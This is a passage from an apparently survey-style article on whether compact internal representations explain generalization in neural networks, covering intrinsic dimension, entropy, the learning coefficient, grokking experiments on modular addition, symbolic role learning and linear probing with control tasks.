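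*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard estimator. If r_j(i) is the distance from vector i to its j-th nearest neighbour among N vectors, then

d ≈ [ 1/(N(k−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ln( r_k(i) / r_j(i) ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1.

The study sets k to 20. Another common method, TwoNN, compares the distances to only the two nearest neighbours. In a cloud with 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is on average about 5% farther away than the first.

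A language model produces a separate vector for every token at every layer, so researchers also have to choose which vectors to compare. Most studies use the vector at the last token of each passage because, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) explains, only that vector can contain information about the whole passage in a transformer that processes text from left to right. The result therefore depends on the collection of texts as well as the model.

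The estimated dimensions are consistently small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models from three families, whose vectors had between 768 and 2,048 numbers. In each model, the dimension rose through the early layers to a peak of about 19 to 22 and then fell towards the last layer. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) tested larger models, with more than 3,500 numbers per vector, on 50,000 hundred-word passages from Wikipedia. The dimension also peaked in the middle layers of all these models, although OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak near the end. A plausible interpretation is that the early layers combine information from the context and later layers discard information that isn't needed for the next prediction.

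A low dimension does not mean that a model is competent, however. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions between 5 and 38 in models of many sizes, on both artificial and real tasks. One of these models, GPT-2 Large, answered between 22% and 24% of questions correctly on four subsets of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. This is no better than chance, yet the model's last layer used only about 19 to 22 dimensions. Among Llama models, better performance was associated with a lower dimension in the last layer, but the study describes the measure as only a weak proxy for generalization. The comparison also used accuracy on fixed question sets, so it does not show how well the models would perform if the questions were changed.

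### Entropy and the shape of representations

Intrinsic dimension treats a direction that carries a lot of variation much like one that carries a little. Matrix-based entropy takes the amounts into account. Let R be a matrix with one row for the vector of each token, let K = RRᵀ, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of K, which measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a chosen number α other than 1, the entropy is

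S_α = 1/(1−α) · log Σᵢ ( λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ )^α.

The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one line through the origin, and log m if their squared lengths are spread evenly over m directions.

Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, tracked this entropy while training a 12-layer GPT model on 0.73 billion tokens of web text. The entropy fell even though the model was trained only to reduce the ordinary loss. At each step, Yu also compared the change in weights that would reduce the loss with the change that would reduce the entropy. The two changes alternated between pointing in broadly the same direction and opposing each other. Yu calls these alternations memorization-compression cycles, though they were irregular.

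Yu then built the alternation into training. The procedure minimizes loss until progress stalls, then minimizes loss and entropy together, and returns to loss alone if prediction gets worse. Adding an entropy penalty throughout training had often made the representations collapse, driving entropy close to zero and worsening predictions. With alternation, entropy in the layers with the entropy penalty fell by 70.5% on average, and loss on held-out text fell from 3.31 to 3.15.

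In one of Yu's experiments, a model learned to multiply numbers of one to three digits and was then tested on numbers of four to six digits. Alternating training reduced its loss on the longer problems by 35% and its entropy by 47%. This is better evidence than a correlation across training steps, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model computed the longer products correctly. In another experiment, which trained a small network on two conflicting tasks, alternating training cut entropy by 80% on one task and 91% on the other compared with ordinary mixed training. The error on both tasks stayed at 0.03, so representations can become far more compact without any change in performance.

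Yu also offers a theorem in which the generalization gap shrinks as the entropy of the representations falls. Its proof applies a bound to the later part of the network as though the earlier part were fixed in advance, a weakness it shares with the original information bottleneck theory. The theorem also uses a different entropy from the matrix-based entropy Yu measured. A thousand different vectors along a single line have a matrix-based entropy of zero, but if they are equally likely, identifying one of them takes about ten bits.

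Other work suggests that generalization does not always improve when representations contract. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* found that the range of dimensions in use first widens and later narrows. It measured this range by effective rank, the exponential of an entropy like Yu's, which approximates the number of directions in use. Memorization of short word sequences peaked during the widening, while performance on other tasks improved markedly during the narrowing.

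During post-training, imitating example answers and learning from human preferences widened the representations again. These methods improved results on data like the training data but reduced robustness to other data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers narrowed the representations, and the models earned more reward but gave less varied answers. These results link the geometry of representations to robustness, but the methods also differ in their data and objectives, so we can't attribute the loss of robustness to the wider representations.

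Conklin and Kenny Smith measured structure more directly in *Representations as Language* (2024). They treated the mapping from sentences to activations as a kind of language and asked how systematically it relates vectors to the words and contexts they represent. In their transformers, the ordinary loss fell first. The representations then became robust to noise, and performance on unfamiliar kinds of input started to rise only during that second phase. The measures could also predict which models would generalize best. They are closer to what a test of robustness needs, but they require the researcher to decide which properties of the input count as structure.

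### How precisely the weights have to be set

A trained network may have billions of weights but be insensitive to the exact values of most of them. A description of the network can then be short, because it can omit most of the weights' digits. The local learning coefficient measures this insensitivity. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

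If a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss rises above its minimum by a² + b², the settings that keep the rise below ε fill a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If only the sum of the weights matters, so that the loss rises by (a + b)², the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. When ε is made a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks to a hundredth, but the strip's width shrinks only to a tenth. Specifying an acceptable setting therefore takes 6.6 more bits in the first network and 3.3 more in the second.

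In general, the volume of acceptable settings for small ε is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m makes a smaller correction, and λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. The local version describes only the neighbourhood of the weights that training reached. In practice, researchers sample settings near those weights and record how much the loss rises.

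Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, link the coefficient to description length. They prove that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds that of the ideal code, the one a sender could use who already knew the true distribution, by

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term,

where n is the number of examples. If λ is 1,000, increasing the data from one million to ten million examples adds about 3,300 bits, since a larger dataset justifies stating the model more precisely. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly. Natural text does not meet the first assumption, and nobody knows the true coefficient of a large transformer.

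The team therefore compared its estimates with a more practical measure, how much a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a fixed amount. Compression methods include quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer possible values, factorization, which replaces a large matrix with the product of smaller ones, and pruning, which removes weights, often the smallest. The main comparisons applied quantization and factorization to models from the open Pythia family, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights and at many points during training. Models with a higher estimated coefficient were generally harder to compress. For quantization, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

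This agreement makes it more likely that both methods measure a real property of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues argue that such a property could help predict behaviour outside the training distribution, because a general solution may take up fewer weights than a memorized one. The comparison with quantization does not test that claim, since it relates one measure of complexity to another. A low coefficient also would not rule out a shortcut such as plain addition.

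A different measure of weights is also called intrinsic dimension. It is the smallest number of adjustable quantities needed to adapt a trained model to a new task. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment in which 200 such quantities were enough to get RoBERTa, a model with 335 million weights, to 90% of its full performance on a task. The experiment shows that little had to change for that task, but not that the knowledge already in RoBERTa was compact. How the two are related remains unclear.

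### Separating memorized material by curvature

Like a total description length, the learning coefficient counts general rules and memorized text together. Merullo and colleagues tried to separate them in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a memorized passage, some directions are very sharp because a small change destroys the recall. Those directions hardly matter for other text, so their curvature is low when averaged over a large dataset. A direction that many inputs rely on has a higher average curvature, even if it is less sharp for each input.

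The team split weight matrices into components and removed those with the lowest average curvature, without having to label the memorized passages first. The edited language models recited much less memorized text. Compared with a recent unlearning method, the edit was better at suppressing recitation of passages it had not targeted and did less damage to general prediction.

The effects on other tasks were uneven. The models kept most of their ability to reason logically and to answer questions when the prompt contained the relevant facts. They got worse at recalling facts from memory, as expected, and also at arithmetic. These differences are evidence about how knowledge is organized, which a total loss or dimension can't provide, but they don't measure how the models perform under changed conditions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized directions in the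 weights even when a model has not memorized the particular problem, which is surprising because the rules of arithmetic are short.

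## Controlled training experiments: whether compactness causes generalization

Measurements of trained models can show that compactness and generalization often occur together, but better data or longer training might produce both. To test whether one causes the other, researchers train many small networks on tasks whose rules they know, changing one condition at a time. Modular addition is the most common task, because a network trained on part of the addition table often memorizes its examples first and learns the rule much later.

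### Grokking and the algorithm behind it

In 2022 Alethea Power and others reported that small transformers could answer all their training examples correctly, fail on unseen ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon fitted those pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through them to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the rest.

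The trained network represents each number as an angle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Adding two angles takes the remainder automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network stores only the cosine and sine of each angle, so its attention and MLP layers combine them by multiplication:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

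sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the output matrices then compute

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network's score for c, its logit, is a weighted sum of these values over a few frequencies.

When adding 60 and 50 modulo 97 with k = 1, the two angles are 222.68 and 185.57 degrees. Their sum, less a full turn, is 48.25 degrees, which is the angle of the correct answer, 13. The first identity gives the cosine of this angle as (−0.735)(−0.995) − (−0.678)(−0.097), or 0.67. The answer 13 then scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, only slightly less. Adding a second frequency, k = 20, puts neighbouring numbers 74 degrees apart at that frequency. The closest competitors are now 8 and 18, which each total 1.93, against 2 for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues'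 network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. The MLP's output depended on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 nats from uniform guessing.

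The same tests showed that a gradual change inside the network preceded the sudden jump in accuracy. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the circle algorithm grew stronger while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the removal of these answers to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, their networks did not grok.

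Grokking experiments usually split the input pairs at random between training and test sets, so they provide little evidence about robust generalization. They do provide a clear example of a network moving from memorizing answers to computing them with a rule.

### Why the rule replaces the table

If the memorized answers already fit every training pair, it is not obvious why training should replace them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the rule is cheaper in terms of weights. With weight decay, training minimizes

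L = L(prediction) + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all weights and α sets the strength of the decay. A network that is always right can still reduce the first term by giving correct answers higher logits, but this usually requires larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces high logits from small weights. Grokking occurs, on this account, when the rule is more efficient than the table but slower to learn.

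The table also requires larger weights as the number of entries grows, while the rule does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which the table requires smaller weights than the rule. Varma and colleagues first tested the two solutions separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data to make them use the rule. The networks that memorized needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the dataset grew, but dataset size made no difference for those that used the rule.

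They then predicted a new effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all pairs until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. Although the rule still fitted every example in the subset, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero when the subset was below a critical size. This size was the same at every strength of weight decay. Under the theory, networks trained on subsets near the critical size can also learn a mixture of the two solutions. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six networks ended with partial accuracy on unseen pairs, including one with 83%.

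Ungrokking is strong evidence that the size of the weights each of the two solutions needs affects which one a network keeps. Weight size is different from description length, and a solution that is very short as a program can need large weights in a transformer. The rule for addition modulo 97 takes fewer bits to describe than a table once there are fifteen pairs. In Varma and colleagues' networks, which worked modulo 113, the rule needed smaller weights than the table only once there were more than a thousand pairs.

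Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because some networks grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay. Their experiments also do not isolate compactness, because they change the data and infer the effect of circuit efficiency from the result.

### One task, several algorithms

Networks may compute the answer differently even when they have the same accuracy and their token vectors form equally tidy circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention weights and used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

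The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' vectors instead of multiplying their parts. For any given answer, the midpoints of all the pairs that produce it lie on a line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the answer from the slice in which a midpoint falls. The logits of the two algorithms at a single frequency are

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

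The extra factor weakens the answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. The Clock network reached 100% with three.

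A researcher who found only the circle would not know which algorithm the network used or which pairs it was most likely to get wrong. The number of frequencies also varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in simple MLPs the number of frequencies was about half the modulus, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

How compact a representation looks also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. Networks that grok modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵,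 or 5. In a transform based on the exponents, the network's vectors again use few frequencies, so the solution is compact.

### Whether falling rank causes grokking

Several researchers have proposed that simplification drives the change from a memorized table to a general rule. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible route in which weight decay pushes a network's weight matrices towards low rank, which leads the network to generalize. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, make a broader claim based on a 48-layer transformer. The estimated complexity of its weights fell as it grokked, and skipping the attention heads in sixteen middle layers afterwards hardly affected its accuracy. But the complexity fell while test accuracy was rising, so it is unclear from this observation which change caused the other.

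Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested the order of events and then the cause. Their main measure was effective rank, applied to weight matrices instead of activations. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output. The strengths of these parts are the matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

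effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

A matrix with exactly ten nonzero singular values, all equal, has an effective rank of 10. A matrix with exactly two, one three times as large as the other, has an effective rank of about 1.75.

Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from different random starting weights, and 29 grokked. All 29 fitted their training pairs within 250 steps. The onset of grokking, which they define as the first step with 95% test accuracy, came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the MLP's input matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late. If memorization had triggered the fall, the fall should have come at roughly the same step in every run.

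Effective rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34%, so the fall was part of the transition, although most of it came later. From step 4,000 to the end of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in seven that memorized without grokking. Mehendale and Chopra left out the steps before 4,000 because weight decay shrinks the random starting weights in every network, which lowers effective rank whether or not the network learns the rule.

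For each matrix, they also counted the fewest of its strongest directions they could keep without changing the network's outputs by more than 10%. The count was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix, three thousand steps before the onset, and 8 to 13 in the final networks. For most matrices, half of this decrease had happened by the time test accuracy reached about 60%, as the memorized answers were disappearing.

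Mehendale and Chopra tested whether low rank helps by limiting it from the start of training. They replaced a matrix with the product of two thinner ones, which caps the product's rank at their shared inner dimension. Splitting a matrix this way changes training even when the inner dimension is too large to limit the rank, so the proper comparison is a network with a split matrix and no rank limit, shown in the first row below. They ran each setting five times.

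| Highest rank allowed | MLP input matrix: runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) | Token vectors: runs that grokked | Mean onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | none |

The final solution needs about 13 directions in the MLP input matrix and 8 in the matrix of token vectors. Most of these rank limits were high enough to allow that, but they still delayed grokking or made it less likely. In a few settings, grokking began earlier on average than in the comparison runs, but those averages exclude runs that never grokked within the 25,000 steps allowed. With five runs per setting, the results are also erratic. For example, limiting the token vectors to rank 24 gave a better result than limiting them to rank 32.

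Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause. Their experiment rules out the idea that restricting a network to fewer directions makes it find the rule sooner. But they limited rank from the first training step, and a network may need spare directions to find the rule and benefit from losing them later. The results also do not refute Varma and colleagues' theory, which concerns weight size rather than effective rank.

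A second architecture gives clearer evidence that generalization doesn't require few directions. Mehendale and Chopra trained a simple MLP with squared error instead of the usual loss. It reached 100% test accuracy, but its first matrix needed about 122 of its 128 directions before the onset and 127 at the end. Networks that had memorized random labels needed 123, so on this measure the network that generalized was no more compact than the ones that memorized.

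Soon after the onset, the number of directions the MLP needed to maintain its accuracy fell from 110 to 65, though its outputs still depended on nearly all the directions. Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so once the correct answer has a bigger lead, one can remove more directions without changing the prediction.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to skip the memorization phase by restricting the geometry of a network's representations or forcing the network to treat the two input numbers symmetrically. These constraints are designed for a particular solution, so they build knowledge of that solution into the network. Even where they speed up learning, they can't show that compactness in general would do the same.

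### The same algorithm on more or fewer neurons

Another way to test compactness is to change it while keeping the algorithm the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) did this by changing how training distributes its corrections among neurons. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on addition modulo 31.

They measured how evenly a layer used its neurons from the length aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weight vector. For n neurons, the participation ratio is

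PR = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n Σⱼ aⱼ²).

It equals 1 if all neurons have equally strong outgoing weights. If half have equal weights and the rest have none, it is 0.5. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons.

Under the standard training method, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons, and 84 of its 256 neurons were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which gradually shrinks neurons that receive much smaller corrections than others. When they rescaled the corrections to the same size for every neuron, without changing their direction, the effective number rose to 254. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay had the same effect, which supports their explanation.

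The concentrated and spread-out networks both used the Fourier algorithm, and further checks ruled out the Pizza version. Average accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.8% for the concentrated networks and 97.6% for the spread-out ones. When the team applied the change only after a network had grokked, the computation spread across nearly all neurons and test accuracy stayed at 99.7%. A concentrated circuit is therefore not necessary for generalization on this task, at least once the network has learned the rule.

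The number of neurons did affect what happened when Sager and colleagues damaged or retrained the networks. When they repeatedly deleted the most important remaining neuron, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated network and after 61 in the spread-out one. But when they removed the neurons with the weakest outgoing weights first, the concentrated network could lose 62% of its neurons before accuracy dropped to 90%, compared with 20% for the spread-out network.

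They also retrained both networks on subtraction, which uses the same frequencies in a different combination. The concentrated network needed 640 passes to reach 90% accuracy, while the spread-out one needed 1,540, slightly more than a new network. Most of the concentrated network's advantage came from its unused neurons, which were available for the new task, rather than from a more compact representation of arithmetic. When the team removed those neurons before retraining, the concentrated network needed 1,204 passes. Both networks learned multiplication, which requires different frequencies, more slowly than a new network did.

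The concentration mostly happened before test accuracy reached 95%, whereas most of the fall in effective rank in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers came later. In Sager and colleagues' standard runs, participation was at least 0.997 when the network had fitted its training pairs. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%, and changed little afterwards.

These results are compatible because participation measures how many neurons are in use, while effective rank measures how many directions they write to. If 256 neurons all write to the same direction with equal strength, participation is at its maximum of 1, but the effective rank of their output matrix is at its minimum, also 1. If only ten neurons are active and each has its own direction, participation is very low and the effective rank is about 10. A network can therefore reduce either the number of neurons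 it uses or the number of directions without reducing the other.

The training methods differed too. In Sager and colleagues' standard setup, the optimizer rescales weight decay together with the corrections, so neurons with weak corrections shrink quickly. Mehendale and Chopra used AdamW, which applies the decay separately. When Sager and colleagues switched to AdamW, participation stayed at about 0.91, so there was little concentration whose timing they could measure. The studies also agree more than their headline results suggest, because by Mehendale and Chopra's count of needed directions, much of the narrowing also came before 95% accuracy. The order of events depends on the measure and the optimizer, so neither result establishes a general law about when networks compress.

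### Diverse data and the use of abstract roles

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) used a task that, unlike modular addition with a random split, has a shortcut that works on the test set but fails elsewhere. Each prompt contains an example of the pattern ABA or ABB in arbitrary tokens, followed by the first two tokens of a new example. The correct continuation of "cat dog dog sun moon" is "moon" because the pattern is ABB, and the correct continuation of "cat dog cat sun moon" is "sun" because the pattern is ABA.

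Their transformers, the size of GPT-2 small, could solve this by representing the abstract role of a token, A or B, separately from its identity. To test this, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They subtracted one average from the activations on a new prompt and added the other. If the model uses a general code for roles, its answer should switch from "moon" to "sun" or vice versa. The flip rate is the share of prompts where the answer switches.

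They next made token identity informative in some training sets by giving part of the vocabulary fixed roles, so that each of those tokens appeared only as A or only as B. The flip rate was 98% when no tokens had fixed roles and close to zero when all of them did. But accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum throughout.

In a reversed-role test, Li and Webb swapped the two groups of tokens, so that those always seen as A now appeared as B. The rule was the same, but any learned association between a token and a role would now give the wrong answer. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 and a fixed role for every token failed the test. With a larger vocabulary, they passed even when every training token had a fixed role, presumably because memorizing thousands of separate associations is harder than learning the pattern.

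Li and Webb varied the training data in other ways as well, but with different vocabulary sizes.

| What changed | Vocabulary size | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, from 200 to 200,000 | 10,000 | near 0% to 100% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role, from 0% to 100% | 100 in the published training curves | 98% to near 0% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 / 100 / 500 or more | 0% / 5% / close to 100% |
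| Number of rules, from 2 to 10 | 100 | 5% to 95% |

The flip rate with 100 tokens, two rules and no fixed roles is 5% in the vocabulary experiment but apparently 98% in the fixed-role experiments. The fixed-role experiments used five million training prompts instead of two million, and their vocabularies ranged from 100 to 20,000 tokens. Li and Webb do not explain why the flip rates differ. The downward trend within the fixed-role experiments is still informative, but one shouldn't combine its starting value with figures from the other experiments.

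Some of the comparisons also don't isolate a single factor. Models trained on only 200 examples had a low flip rate, but they also failed on new prompts of the same kind, so they had generally failed to learn. The ten-rule models saw patterns of five tokens instead of three, so both the number of rules and the length of the examples changed.

The transformer's design mattered less than the data. An MLP with no attention had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000, though it took about 40,000 steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate fell as the share of tokens with fixed roles rose, as the transformer's did, and it also failed the reversed-role test when the vocabulary was small. An MLP can therefore learn a general code for roles, but it may not compute with that code in the same way as a transformer.

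With vocabularies of 50 or 100, transformers first solved the ordinary test without a general code for roles, and their flip rate rose only after much more training. The delay resembles grokking, except that the earlier solution already worked on new prompts of the same kind. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so the change can't depend on it, but they did use another form of regularization, dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

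### What caused what

These experiments show more about what leads networks to learn general solutions than about whether compactness causes generalization. Removing training pairs made networks stop using the rule for modular addition, and reducing the variety of tokens made them rely on associations that failed when the roles changed. Both experiments varied the data, and the internal structure and the behaviour changed together. Li and Webb's interventions show that the code for roles affects the model's answers. A full test of whether the code causes robustness would train two models on the same data, make only one of them use the code, and compare them on reversed roles.

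Directly controlling a form of compactness did not improve generalization on modular addition. Limits on rank mostly hindered grokking, and spreading the algorithm over nearly all neurons left it largely intact. In Yu's experiments, however, an entropy penalty lowered the loss on longer multiplication problems, so some kinds of imposed compression may help on some tasks. The most plausible reading is that weight decay and varied data favour general rules, which are often, but not always, compact.

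### From small networks to large ones

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that model size can change the order in which a network learns modular division. They estimated that their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that capacity, a model would need roughly 55,000 weights to memorize the answers for half of all possible pairs with a modulus of 113. Somewhat larger models had room to memorize these answers but learned the rule without a delay. Still larger models memorized the answers first and learned the rule later, which is known as grokking.

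Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and learning the rule. They measured how long each model took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorize the same number of random answers. Larger models did both faster, but memorization sped up more. Consistent grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. From these trends, they predicted that no model size would grok reliably for moduli above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed delayed generalization in all ten runs. Grokking therefore depends on the combination of model and data, and a network may learn a general rule without it.

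Li and Webb saw a similar effect of model size. With a vocabulary of 50, a model with half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, while the usual model, with 86 million weights, had a rate of zero at that point. A small network can appear to learn a more principled solution than a large one trained on the same data, perhaps because it has less capacity for the alternative.

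Language models also learn thousands of tasks at once. Varma and colleagues point out that the sharp transition in modular addition requires two distinct groups of solutions, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. Language probably involves many circuits with intermediate learning speeds and efficiencies, none of which fits all the data alone. A model might replace memorized answers with a rule for one task while still memorizing another.

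*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) provides some evidence of such local transitions. The researchers studied ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They treated a training passage as memorized once its loss had become low and stable, and matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions tended to rise some time after the loss on the related passages had settled, and the delay differed between groups. During the delay, the model increasingly sent different passages through the same experts.

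This sharing would be expected if the model were replacing separate solutions with common ones. But the researchers observed only one training run and did not test whether changing the routing changes generalization. Low loss is also weak evidence of memorization in a model that sees most text only once, because the model may be predicting a passage from a general pattern it has already learned. Mehendale and Chopra could detect the order of events in their transformers because they had 29 runs, a checkpoint every 250 steps and a rule they already knew, and nobody has comparable evidence for a large language model.

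## Probing: reading a concept from activations

In the modular addition experiments, researchers knew the rule in advance and could look for the circles it implied. Nobody knows such a rule for most of what a language model does, so researchers often start from a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the location of a city, and check whether a probe can read it from the activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed.

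### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers run labelled sentences through the model and save the activation vector h at one layer, usually at the last token. For a yes-or-no property, the most common probe is logistic regression, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes as

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns any score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and researchers then test the probe on activations that were not used in training. A simpler version, the difference-of-means probe, sets w to the average activation of one class minus the average of the other.

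Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Two true statements give (2, 5) and (4, 3), and two false ones give (0, 3) and (2, 1). Neither number alone separates the groups, because both contain a vector with 2 as its first number and a vector with 3 as its second. The averages are (3, 4) and (1, 2), so their difference, w, is (2, 2). Both true statements score 14 and both false ones score 6, so a threshold of 10 separates them. A new statement at (1, 5) scores 12, so the probe classifies it as true.

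A common measure of such probes is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 when the ranking is exactly reversed. For quantities such as latitude, researchers use linear regression and report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

### Control tasks

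A probe can succeed because it learned the task itself, using little more from the network than the identity of each word. It can also succeed when the network contains the information but doesn't use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network with an accurate representation of the world that its later layers don't use. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

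"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduces a control task with random labels to measure how well a probe can memorize. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

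Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could memorize most of the random tags too. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags.

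Critics have questioned whether random tags are a fair comparison. The control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this may make the task trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes from the probe alone. Activations that make a word's identity easy to read also make its random tag easy to learn, so low selectivity may be partly due to the network.

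Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

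### Description-length probing

Selectivity depends heavily on the design of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels instead of counting the probe's errors. They use the prequential code, which they call the online code. The sender and receiver both have the activations, and the sender encodes each block of labels with a probe trained on the earlier blocks. For the first block, the sender assigns equal probability to every class.

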